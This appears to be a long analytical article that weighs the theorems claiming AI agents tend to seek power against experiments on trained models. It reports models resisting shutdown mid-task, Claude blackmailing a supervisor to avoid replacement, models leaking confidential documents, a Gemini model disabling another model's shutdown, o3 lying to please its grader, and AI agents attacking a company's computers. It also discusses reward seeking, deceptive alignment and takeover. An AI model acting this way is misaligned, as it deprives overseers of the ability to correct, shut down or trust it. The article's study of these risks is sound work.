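Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it usually identified that authority correctly. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one point of style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in one of these models, compared with 33 in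 the original model, and 15 in the other, compared with 2 in its original.

The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and from versions without safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to make the documents work. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence that Olmo doesn't seek reward, but a better reason not to assume that every training run has the same effect as OpenAI's training of o3.

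Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training tasks that are easy to cheat on from other training tasks. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This representation evidently helped the model score well, and policy-gradient training strengthens whatever the model does on its way to a high score.

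### Why reasoning about reward might spread

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) generalizes this into a way of predicting motives. Patterns of thought that help cause their own selection become more common in training, though the outcome also depends on how common they were at the start. This is consistent with Turner's point that a trained system doesn't automatically think about reward, but it also explains how a motive that starts out rare could become dominant.

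*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a result from evolutionary biology called the Price equation. In its simplest form, it reads:

change in the average level of a trait = covariance of the trait with fitness ÷ average fitness

In training, reward takes the place of fitness. When outputs with the trait get more reward than outputs without it, the covariance is positive and the trait spreads. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher reward, and can spread because it accompanies something else that does. In a constructed test, the experimenters set how strongly a trait correlated with good actions, and the equation closely tracked the trait's rise or fall. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, just as the cleaning robot can't learn from a button it never presses.

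Suppose a model reasons about the grader in one attempt for every 1,000 in which it simply does the task, and that this attempt gets 1 percent more reward. If each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt in proportion to its reward, the two kinds become equally common after about 700 rounds. If reasoning about the grader brings no extra reward, the ratio stays at one to 1,000 however long training lasts. Extra reward is likely wherever the grader makes mistakes that the model can exploit.

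Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several models and training methods.

One such pressure may come from the variety of the tasks. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This might happen because variety limits how often a specialized strategy is reinforced. If 1,000 training episodes all come from one kind of task, a strategy that works only on that task can be reinforced in all of them. If the episodes are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, such a strategy can be reinforced in at most ten, while one that works on every task can still be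 reinforced in all 1,000. Turner raised this possibility in 2022 with his example of mazes and sonnets.

The post derives its hypothesis from a toy mathematical model in which each attempt at a task uses either reasoning about reward or a skill specific to that task. On a single task, reasoning about reward wins if it works better from the start or improves faster. With enough different tasks, it can win even if it starts out very rare, provided that it gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The post describes several of the model's assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that practice at one approach never helps with the other. A commenter objected that reasoning about reward adds overhead, and that an AI model that needs the specific skills anyway may do better by just improving them.

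Arithmetic and trying to do what the user asked also help with many tasks, so general usefulness doesn't favor reward-seeking in particular. Turner noted that broad training selects equally strongly for agents that just do the rewarded activities. Reward-seeking will prevail over a sincere effort to help only if it scores higher, is easier to learn or was more common to begin with. According to a footnote in *Physics of RL*, the same analysis could apply to instrumental power-seeking, if it helps in enough of the training. Whether trained systems seek power would then depend on the tasks that companies choose, which the theorems don't cover.

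### What a reward-seeker would mean for the theorems

In 2022 Turner saw no strong reason to focus on the idea that AI systems would mainly pursue reward. The o3 results from Højmark and colleagues provide one, which removes part of his objection. His more cautious claim holds up better, because the early version of o3 was much less sensitive to its grader than the late one, and Olmo may not have become more sensitive at all. Whether reward becomes a system's goal depends on how people train it.

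But a system that seeks reward is still far from the agent in the 2021 theorems, which has an optimal policy. The late version of o3 kept its promise in 13 percent of trials even when it had learned that the grader rewarded breaking the promise. Models can also misjudge what their graders want. In 2026 OpenAI described elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards in its models. It gives the example of a model that correctly recognises an alignment test but wrongly concludes that it will be rewarded for following every instruction. An optimal policy can't make that mistake, because it is by definition the best policy for the true rewards.

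A reward-seeker's goal is not random either. The patient agent in the earlier example avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 arrangements of its rewards, but a reward-seeker in that position would act on the one arrangement it believed its grader used. If it believed that accepting shutdown earned the highest reward, it would accept, even though agents with most other arrangements would refuse. If it learned that the grader's rewards had changed, it might go to the room instead. The shutdown theorem also requires an agent that cares about the distant future, and a model that cares only about its score on the present task has no reason to care what happens after grading.

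The experiment fits the 2022 theorem somewhat better. Turner and Tadepalli did not require an optimal agent, only one whose behavior would change if its goal changed. In the experiment, new beliefs about the grader changed the behavior of the late version of o3 far more than that of the early one. Still, the theorem counts the settings that would lead a system to each outcome, and in practice the grader's actual preferences and the model's beliefs about them determine which single setting applies.

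Højmark and colleagues worry most about situations in which the grader is absent or flawed, or in which the model could take control of it. A model that wanted high scores above everything else might seek power by trying to seize the process that assigns them. But this behavior would follow from that particular goal, and it would be just as dangerous if most other goals gave no reason for it.

Another kind of reward-seeker pleases its grader for an ulterior reason, such as avoiding retraining that would change its goals. The experiment can't distinguish it from a model that wants approval for its own sake, because both do what they believe the grader rewards. The first model's hidden goal is the one that matters to the argument from power-seeking, and the reward function used in training may reveal very little about it.

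## Does a result about most reward functions tell us about the systems that get built?

One of the decision procedures in Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper is a Pac-Man player with a dial that runs from 1 to 6. At 1 it walks into the ghost and dies, and at the other five settings it survives, so it "tends" to survive in the paper's sense. But if a factory ships every player with the dial at 1, they all die, and the theorem is still true. To predict what the players will do, we have to know how the factory sets the dials.

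AI developers are in the factory's position but have less control over the result. If a trained system pursues a goal at all, it got that goal from a particular training process, and the theorems don't address which goals a training process is likely to produce.

### Counting goals without weighing them

The theorems count every reshuffling of the rewards equally, however likely training is to produce it. For the patient agent, 18 of the 24 assignments favour the room with three exits, so its chance of avoiding shutdown is 75 percent if all 24 are equally likely. Training that rewards deference can cut that chance to 25 percent. Training that made each of those 18 assignments nine times as likely as each of the other six would raise it to 96 percent.

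The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than the count. Deceptive alignment, as Ngo and colleagues describe it, could make it higher, because training would strengthen the harmful goals behind a system's good behaviour. Carlsmith suggests why it could be lower. Humans may seek power because evolution often selected for it, and it may not be very hard to train AI systems not to if developers actively try, which evolution never did.

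Turner conceded part of the problem in a post on realistic objectives. He had assumed that the set of goals people might specify is *closed under permutation*, which means that it includes every reshuffled version of each goal in it. He called that assumption unrealistic. Designers reward an AI for things they can observe, such as touchdowns in football. Reshuffling the rewards of every state in a football game would produce goals that reward one touchdown, penalise another that looks almost the same, and reward some meaningless arrangement of players most of all. Nobody would specify such a goal in practice, but each one still counts toward the "most" in a result about most reward functions.

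The 2022 theorem can account for this by counting only a set of plausible goals, but every reshuffling in the proof must then turn one plausible goal into another. Suppose no developer would give the highest reward to exit B or exit C. That leaves six assignments with the highest reward at shutdown and six with it at exit A. The only swap that still works is the one between shutdown and A, so the guaranteed ratio falls from 3:1 to 1:1. If no developer would give the highest reward to A either, the patient agent always accepts shutdown.

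Turner also considered goals that depend only on certain features of the world. Suppose an agent can go left and end on a triangle, or go right and end on a circle or a star. If its reward depends only on the shape, at least two thirds of the ways of shuffling the three rewards favour going right. Now suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's map coordinates, and the agent can end at (−1, −1) on the left or (1, 1) on the right. With weights of 2 and 3 it goes right, and with weights of −2 and −3 it goes left. Swapping the two weights doesn't change the agent's choice in either case, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that most of these goals favour one direction.

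The tendency disappears for goals about an agent's entire history of actions and observations. Turner found that in a world without chance events, exactly as many of those goals favour dying as favour surviving. He still thought that people can specify a wide enough range of goals for his results to apply in suitable situations. But even when his results apply, the theorem weights every plausible goal equally.

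Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem "designer neutrality". Because the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, they show at most that designers should use some judgement. The 2021 paper's reply, that good reward functions may be hard to find, needs a separate argument.

### Useful, sought and catastrophic

The argument from power-seeking requires agents to pursue power to a catastrophic degree, not just find it useful. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* illustrates the difference with an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to stop on the way to the shop to enhance its own mind or hoard resources, because that would delay the milk. Whether power is worth pursuing depends on the drawbacks of getting it, and those depend on what the agent wants.

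Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the claim about usefulness requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One candidate is that an action promotes a goal if it raises the probability of achieving it, but philosophers disagree about this account.

The largest step in the argument is from seeking power to causing catastrophe. In a reply to critics of their work on AI risk, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that an AI could want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. Similarly, a country may seek power but not wipe out its rivals because it cares at least a little about their people.

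Thorstad makes a similar point about misalignment. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. To endanger humanity, a system would have to care far too little about people losing control, or value something else enough to outweigh that loss. Thorstad doubts that training will produce such extreme errors in systems that understand human morality. As an illustration, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

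That answer shows that the model understood the moral problem, whereas older examples of literal-minded machines tend to assume that the machine would not. It is much weaker evidence of what a model would do when it had something to gain. The late version of o3 lied even though it knew that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty.

### Avoiding shutdown and taking over

Turner's 2021 results are about avoiding shutdown, and Thorstad argues that this supports the wrong part of the case for AI risk. A theorem about avoiding shutdown helps to answer the objection that people could switch off an AI that tried to take over, but it doesn't show that an AI would try to take over.

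Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will also want as many resources as possible, and will want to stop people from closing off its options. But a world without people might offer fewer options, since the agent would have nobody to deal with. The second is that the theorems show agents seeking power as such. But in Turner's sense, an agent has power when it is well placed to achieve a range of goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales also has reason to seek that kind of power.

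The objection is right about what the theorems establish, but it understates the importance of avoiding shutdown. An AI with an ordinary fault is much more dangerous if nobody can switch it off for repairs. If people can switch an AI off, gaining control over them is one way for it to prevent a shutdown. Whether that is the AI's best plan depends on its chances of success and on what else it cares about, which the theorems don't cover.

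In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that if any of them suggested different toppings, the others would agree. Each friend has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer. To conclude from the theorems that AI and humanity would compete for power, one therefore has to assume that the AI's goals conflict with ours, which is a large part of what the argument was supposed to make plausible.

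### Replacing shutdown with five harmless states

One of Thorstad's objections concerns how the model represents shutdown, as a single state that the agent can never leave. Suppose the designers replace that state with Dreamland, a region of many harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the region.

If the patient agent has a Dreamland with five idle states, and the room keeps its three exits, there are eight places to settle. Eight different rewards can be assigned to them in 40,320 ways, and in 25,200 of these, or five-eighths, the highest reward is at an idle state. A patient agent will therefore choose to idle under most assignments. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, idling also offers more POWER, Turner's measure of how well an agent could do on average.

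| Idle side of the model | Share of assignments that favour idling | POWER when idle | POWER in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shutdown state | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Five idle states with separate rewards | 5/8 | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| Five idle states that always have the same reward | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Anyone who trusts the count in the first row should also trust the count in the second. The danger would then have an easy technical fix, because designers could make idling attractive by adding more kinds of sheep. One natural response is that a sophisticated agent would see that the five states are practically the same and value them equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response but points out that it abandons counting states, which is how the theorem reached its conclusion about shutdown.

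Turner's work on features partly solves this problem. If the reward depends only on features the agent cares about, and the idle states share all of those features, those states count as one outcome and the third row applies. But if the exits A, B and C differ only in ways that don't matter to the agent, they also count as one outcome, and the assignments split evenly between idling and the room. Deciding which states to merge therefore requires assumptions about what the agent cares about, and the theorems were appealing because they seemed to need none.

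The real world may have far more outcomes than any idle region people might build, as a defender could add, but the number of outcomes matters only if the agent has some reason to care about the differences between them. A computer can be in an enormous number of states while doing nothing of any consequence.

### Values the agent does not have

An agent acts on the values it has. If it values being shut down above everything else, it will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of those values would make it refuse. Thorstad therefore calls the rearranged values "motivationally inert". The number of such rearrangements could still be worrying if the agent might easily have ended up with one of them, because then it accepted shutdown only by luck.

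Thorstad tests this idea on a person who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to reassign the four numbers, and 18 of them make one of the crimes the best choice, which is the same ratio as for the patient agent. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that a decent person is close to committing these crimes, and adding arson and fraud to the list would not bring the person any closer.

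The example shows that we can't tell from the count alone whether a good outcome depends on luck. It is less reassuring about AI, because we know a lot about how human upbringing usually turns out and have far less experience of training systems more capable than ourselves.

Some defenders of the older argument think the count should at least determine which side has the burden of proof. In an online discussion, one of them compared AI goals to the surface of the most distant Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way. They argued that we can be confident the surface doesn't match any particular map we might draw, because each map is a tiny fraction of the possibilities, even though planets' surfaces aren't drawn at random. Goals that are safe for humanity might be a similarly tiny fraction of possible goals. Another participant replied that nobody understands the range of possible goals well enough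 to say that all but a tiny fraction lead to disaster.

The comparison also leaves out that developers are aiming for particular goals. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggests asking how far a trained system's goals will be from the intended ones, and how much distance is safe. People's values differ too, so some distance must be tolerable. Grace draws an analogy with computer-generated pictures of faces. A face without a nose would look terribly wrong, but systems trained on many photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. That kind of mistake is typical of someone writing a description from memory.

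How far a system's goals are likely to be from the intended ones matters more than how many possible goals are bad, because training could reliably produce good goals even if they are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. But Grace acknowledges that the analogy with picture generators could fail badly. A picture generator's mistakes, such as a missing nose, are visible in its pictures. A system that understands what its trainers want might pretend to want it too, and its real goals could then be almost anything.

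### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar made the most direct attempt to bring training into the theorems. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as every reward function for which the agent's actions were the best choice in the states it visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers train an agent on levels where the coin is always at the far end, so its behaviour fits the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level equally well.

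Next they put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It has never visited the states ahead, so swapping their rewards doesn't change its behaviour in training. The resulting goal therefore still belongs to the set, which satisfies the condition that was a problem for Turner's football example. If the agent is patient enough and there are *n* states ahead that it can keep returning to, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals lead it to avoid shutdown, the same fraction as for the patient agent with *n* exits.

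This goes some way towards answering the complaint about values the agent does not have. The reshuffled goals no longer belong to imaginary agents. Each is a goal that this agent might have, given everything its developers have seen it do. The result depends on six assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list themselves:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely.
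- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No state has a negative reward. (With negative rewards, an agent might shut down to avoid further losses.)
- The agent cares a great deal about the future.
- The agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state that it visited in training.

Their model also gives the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas the patient agent in the example keeps collecting it forever. At a discount rate of 0.9, a single reward of 10 at the next step is worth 9, while a reward of 6 at every step after that is worth 48.6. Under their model, the patient agent would avoid shutdown in all 24 assignments, up from 18, only because the shutdown reward stops after one step.

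The assumption of a random draw is the hardest to accept. When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had learned the wrong goal, but a simple one that carried over to new levels. A random draw from the compatible set would almost never produce such a goal, because it would give unseen states rewards unrelated to those in training. Real training evidently favours some compatible goals over others, and the theorem does not account for this.

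The theorem also requires that the agent has never visited the shutdown state, so it does not apply to a system whose developers included shutdown in its training. However, developers cannot include every circumstance in which they might want to switch the system off, so the question of how it behaves in unfamiliar situations remains. Krakovna and Kramar identified the right question, but their answer depends on ignoring everything training does besides ruling out goals.

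### How much follows from random desires

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random and asks how much would follow. The agent in the argument, Sia, is superintelligent and perfectly rational. Her desires assign a number to each way the world could be, and the numbers are drawn independently, with no built-in preference for any particular world.

If Sia has two acts to choose from, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. When Sia has more acts or faces a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases.

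Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain act is an average over many outcomes, and averages are seldom extreme enough to be the highest value. The effect can be modest. In one illustration with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing each are 38, 33 and 29 percent.

In many decisions, the agent is also more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, because a future self with different desires might choose something she now likes less. This supports one of Bostrom's original claims, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

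Finally, she favours choices that allow more choices later. Suppose five prizes come up one at a time, and she can take the current prize or wait for the next. The first prize is her favourite only one time in five, so she will probably wait. The patient agent prefers the room for the same reason.

But keeping options open can conflict with staying alive. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. Roulette has a one in six chance of killing her, but if she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because many possible plans begin with a round of roulette, Sia may well play. Gallow concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome. An act can also be more likely than its alternatives and still be very unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500 million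 than 456,034, but few will say either.

One reader objected that comparing acts in pairs hides the kind of convergence that matters. In the patient agent's case, shutdown has a higher reward than exit A in 12 of the 24 assignments, and the same is true for B and for C, so every pair is evenly matched. The agent still avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24, because it can reach any of the three exits by entering the room. Gathering resources could likewise be the first step in most of the best plans even if no plan is more likely than any other. Gallow's third bias allows for this. In reply to a similar case, Gallow said that plans with more choices also tend to be less predictable, which counts against them, and that it was hard to say which effect would be stronger.

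Another reader thought Sia's desires were unrealistic because agents usually value similar worlds similarly. Gallow asked critics of the random draw which distribution they would use instead. Anyone who claims that AI systems "probably" will or won't seek power can fairly be asked the same question, and answering it requires knowing how training works.

### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney's paper comes closest to a published answer to Thorstad and Gallow. It responds to the 2024 version of Thorstad's critique and aims to defend only one premise of the argument for AI risk, that power is useful for most goals.

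Tarsney drops the Markov decision process and represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events. The agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over final outcomes. Tarsney treats the agent's goal as random because we know nothing about it, except that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. If one choice keeps everything that another offers and adds something new, the agent is more likely to take the first. If the first choice expands the range of achievable probabilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it.

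Gallow warned that defining power this way makes its usefulness almost trivial, since birthday candles are also useful to have if they cost nothing. Tarsney replies that simple results can still be informative. For example, staying alive never reduces what an agent can achieve if, by doing nothing, it can always bring about whatever its death would. An agent may also be willing to give something up or take a risk for the extra power.

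But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all choices in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent pick one outcome to rule out, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it pick one outcome and raise its probability to one half, leaving the other three at one sixth each.

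An agent that likes every outcome but one will rule that one out, because it then always gets an outcome it likes, instead of only five times in six. An agent that likes only one outcome will make that outcome more likely, because it then gets it half the time instead of a third of the time. Neither choice offers more power in general. We would have to know whether the agent likes many outcomes or few, and we can't learn that by reshuffling its values, because reshuffling doesn't change how many outcomes it likes.

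The exception is an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it wants with certainty. Absolute power serves every goal at least as well as anything else does, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence will predict behaviour better if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining that much power. It may predict very little in a world with many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and takes a lot of resources. Carlsmith had also suggested that the classic argument depends on how easily an AI could take over.

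Tarsney says that even a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the theorems because "most" can mean half. But the 50 percent would describe an agent whose goals we know nothing about, and Tarsney acknowledges giving no argument that real AI goals will be anything like random. Tarsney treats power-seeking as a default tendency that developers may struggle to remove. Training doesn't start with a randomly chosen goal and then correct it, however, so the tendency of agents with random goals may not be the right default.

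### Which objections apply to the 2022 theorem

Thorstad concentrates on the 2021 paper and expects many of the criticisms to carry over to later theorems. Most of them do.

| Objection | Turner and colleagues (2021) | Turner and Tadepalli (2022) | Krakovna and Kramar (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes that agents act optimally | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |
| Counts goals without weighing them | Applies | Applies | Applies to goals that fit the training |
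| Concerns shutdown, not takeover | Applies | Applies to its examples | Applies |
| Depends on how the model divides up outcomes | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Relies on values the agent does not have | Applies | Applies | Partly answered |

The 2022 theorem is better suited to questions about takeover because it can compare any two sets of outcomes. In principle, one set could contain the futures in which an AI takes control and the other those in which it doesn't. Someone would then have to show that changing the settings of a real training process redirects systems from the second set to the first, and in more ways than the reverse. Turner and Tadepalli did this kind of analysis for leaving the first room of a video game, but they only speculated about power over the world.

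Their theorem is also more vulnerable to the objection about weights, because its settings can be anything that affects what training produces, not just goals. Companies choose settings for the results they produce and test systems before release, so the settings behind released systems are very unrepresentative of all possible settings. This selection should remove many systems that seek power openly, but it can't remove a system that behaves well in every test and seeks power only in situations the testers never tried.

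## What has been observed in AI systems, and does it bear the theorems out?

Since 2025, AI models have resisted shutdown and blackmailed a supervisor in experiments, and in July 2026 several hundred of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers. Such cases do not automatically count as successes for the theorems. Experiments cannot refute a theorem, but they can test whether trained systems behave like the agents it describes.

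Those agents avoid shutdown only because it would interfere with their goals. A system like them would keep its options open while pursuing many unrelated goals, and would do so more often when shutdown would remove more of those options. It would also accept shutdown whenever that served its goal best. One model that resists shutdown while pursuing one goal doesn't show this pattern.

### How an experiment could test the theorems

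Suppose experimenters put a system in the patient agent's position 24 times, once for each way of assigning the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 0 to shutdown and the three exits.

| How the system chooses | Accepts when shutdown is worth 10 (6 cases) | Accepts when an exit is worth 10 (18 cases) | Accepts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the goal it is given | 6 | 0 | 6 of 24 |
| Picks one of the four outcomes at random | 1.5 on average | 4.5 on average | 6 of 24 on average |
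| Always tries to stay on | 0 | 0 | 0 of 24 |
| Always obeys a request to shut down | 6 | 18 | 24 of 24 |

A system that pursues its goal and a system that chooses at random accept shutdown equally often, so experimenters can't distinguish them by counting how often each accepts. They would have to check whether the choice changes with the goal. They could also add more outcomes that the system can reach only by staying on. A system that pursued its goal would then accept shutdown less often, while the rate would stay the same for a system that always tried to stay on or always obeyed.

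Published experiments have been much less controlled, because language models have tendencies from training, receive instructions that can conflict, and often identify the scenario as a possible test.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known experiments are by Palisade Research, the group that found o3 interfering with a shutdown mechanism. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines a fuller version by Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

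Nobody had yet told the models to accept shutdown. When the user's message told them to comply, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was 67 percent when the message made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, and 2 percent when the message put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". By contrast, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter prompting raised Grok 4's resistance from 93 to 97 percent. Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and where it appeared, which may explain the difference.

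Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test, mainly on the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials of each version. The team used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around before complying.

| What the model was told | Trials in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
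| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it after its machine is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, with the shutdown request coming after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. The team read Gemini's reasoning in the trials where it failed to comply and found it trying to finish its task or save its work. The reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The team concluded that the instructions were ambiguous and that this environment gave little evidence of a drive to survive. They did not rule out such a drive, and they warned that resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

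The team's results are good evidence that these models don't strongly value survival for its own sake. They are much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is behaving like Russell's coffee robot. A critic made this point in an online discussion of the reanalysis, adding that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with a task. One of the team replied that when a prompt gives a model a goal, it can also limit that goal. That team member was more worried about a model that carried its own long-term goal from one situation to the next.

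The critic thought the risk would be much the same without such a lasting goal, because a model given a new goal in every session could still work out each time that staying on would help. This is close to the theorems' result, but Palisade and DeepMind gave their models essentially one goal, solving maths problems, so the experiments can't show how many other goals would have the same effect.

The last row of the table fits the theorems' patient agent badly. An agent with a random goal about the state of the world would usually have as much reason to keep running after a maths test as during it. Gemini showed no sign of this. Either its goal ended with the task, as LeCun had said the coffee robot's would, or Gemini was obeying the latest instruction.

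In the version where a newer model replaces Gemini, being wiped would rule out more of Gemini's future options than being switched off would. Compliance stayed at 100 percent, but the instruction to put shutdown first may have outweighed any preference Gemini had. A more sensitive test would combine replacement with the weaker warning, under which 16 percent of trials already ended in some other action.

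Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from Palisade's work. The models weren't doing anything that could cause serious harm, it was one study of one task, the problem lay mostly with one model out of thirteen, and clearer instructions could remove it. Thorstad suggests that the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. That inference is fair for models that were clearly told to comply with shutdown. Without such instructions, o3 and GPT-5 resisted in most trials, and people who deploy AI agents won't always think to mention shutdown.

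### Blackmail, leaks and replacement

In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to a fictional company's emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic then tested models from other companies for its study *Agentic Misalignment*. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages in which Anthropic's researchers report that models from every major provider they tested showed at least some willingness to commit acts like blackmail or corporate espionage. In extreme scenarios, some models took actions that could have led to a person's death. At the time, the researchers knew of no such case in real use.

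A related test gave the models a goal that conflicted with the company's and a chance to leak confidential documents. According to LawAI, a legal research group, all 16 models leaked them in at least some trials. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 4 percent of trials and GPT-4o in 6 percent, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models did so in 99 or 100 percent.

Leaking a document served the assigned goal directly, without the model first having to gain lasting power, so the test measures whether models stay loyal to a company more than whether they keep their options open. The differences between models are also hard to explain with the theorems. The models faced the same kind of choice, so a range from 4 to 100 percent must come mostly from how companies built and trained them.

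Anthropic also tested a version without the conflict of goals. The company in the scenario planned to replace the model with a better-performing one that had the same priorities, and most models still resorted to blackmail. An agent that cared only about its goal would have little reason to do this, because the new model would pursue the same goal more effectively. Some models doubted that the replacement had the same priorities, which would give them a reason to resist. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, or invented an ethical rule that allowed it. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of a wish to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

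Prompts in such experiments often stress how important the model's goal is. Google DeepMind researchers found that sabotage or scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when they left this language out, as Fortune (2026) reported. They also found that the prompts businesses use almost never contain it. The drop fits instrumental convergence well, because a model with no strong goal has little reason to protect itself, but it fits equally well with the theory that models are trying to follow emphatic instructions.

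Another 2026 experiment is harder to fit to either theory. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, including Dawn Song, tested whether models would protect *other* models from shutdown. Song told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task or goal. Some models protected others anyway. For example, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had previously had good interactions with.

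The theorems give no reason to expect this, because they are about an agent's own options. A second article in Fortune (2026) reports several explanations from the researchers, including that the models might be imitating the way people protect those they care about, or that they might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If imitation can make a model protect a stranger, it could also make a model protect itself, since people's writing includes many characters who don't want to die. So when a model resists its own shutdown, experimenters need to rule out imitation before they attribute the resistance to planning.

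### A benchmark of instrumental reasoning

He and colleagues published a broader test, InstrumentalEval, in 2025. It has 76 tasks in six categories, including evading shutdown, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour and pretending to be aligned. A second AI model reads each answer and scores it for signs of instrumental reasoning.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used this benchmark to follow the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its training. The model's developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. If reinforcement learning makes systems more inclined to seek power, as Turner and Tadepalli speculated, one would look for the effect in the final stage.

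| Stage of training | Tasks with instrumental reasoning, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 19 |
| After training on pairs of answers | 29 |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 35 |
| Step 800 | 17 |
| Final version | 9 |

Between the first and last rows, the model stopped producing such reasoning on 13 tasks and started on 3. A larger version of Olmo 3 also produced it on fewer tasks at the end of training (17) than after training on the example answers (27). Alparslan and colleagues checked whether harmful-sounding wording in some tasks could explain the pattern, but it could account for only a small part of the variation in scores.

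The rise in the middle is less certain than the table suggests. At step 200, a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of the answers, and two judges who each flagged 46 percent of answers at random would agree on about half. The judges agreed on 88 percent of the final version's answers, but two judges who each flagged 12 percent at random would agree on 79 percent. The length of each answer was also limited, so if the later versions reasoned at greater length, some of their answers may have been cut off before they got to a plan.

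Even if the fall is real, it is weak evidence against the theorems. Olmo learned from problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, where keeping its options open would seldom have increased its reward. The benchmark measures what a model writes about a scenario, and as Alparslan and colleagues point out, a high score doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding goal. The result does undermine the idea that more reinforcement learning always increases power-seeking.

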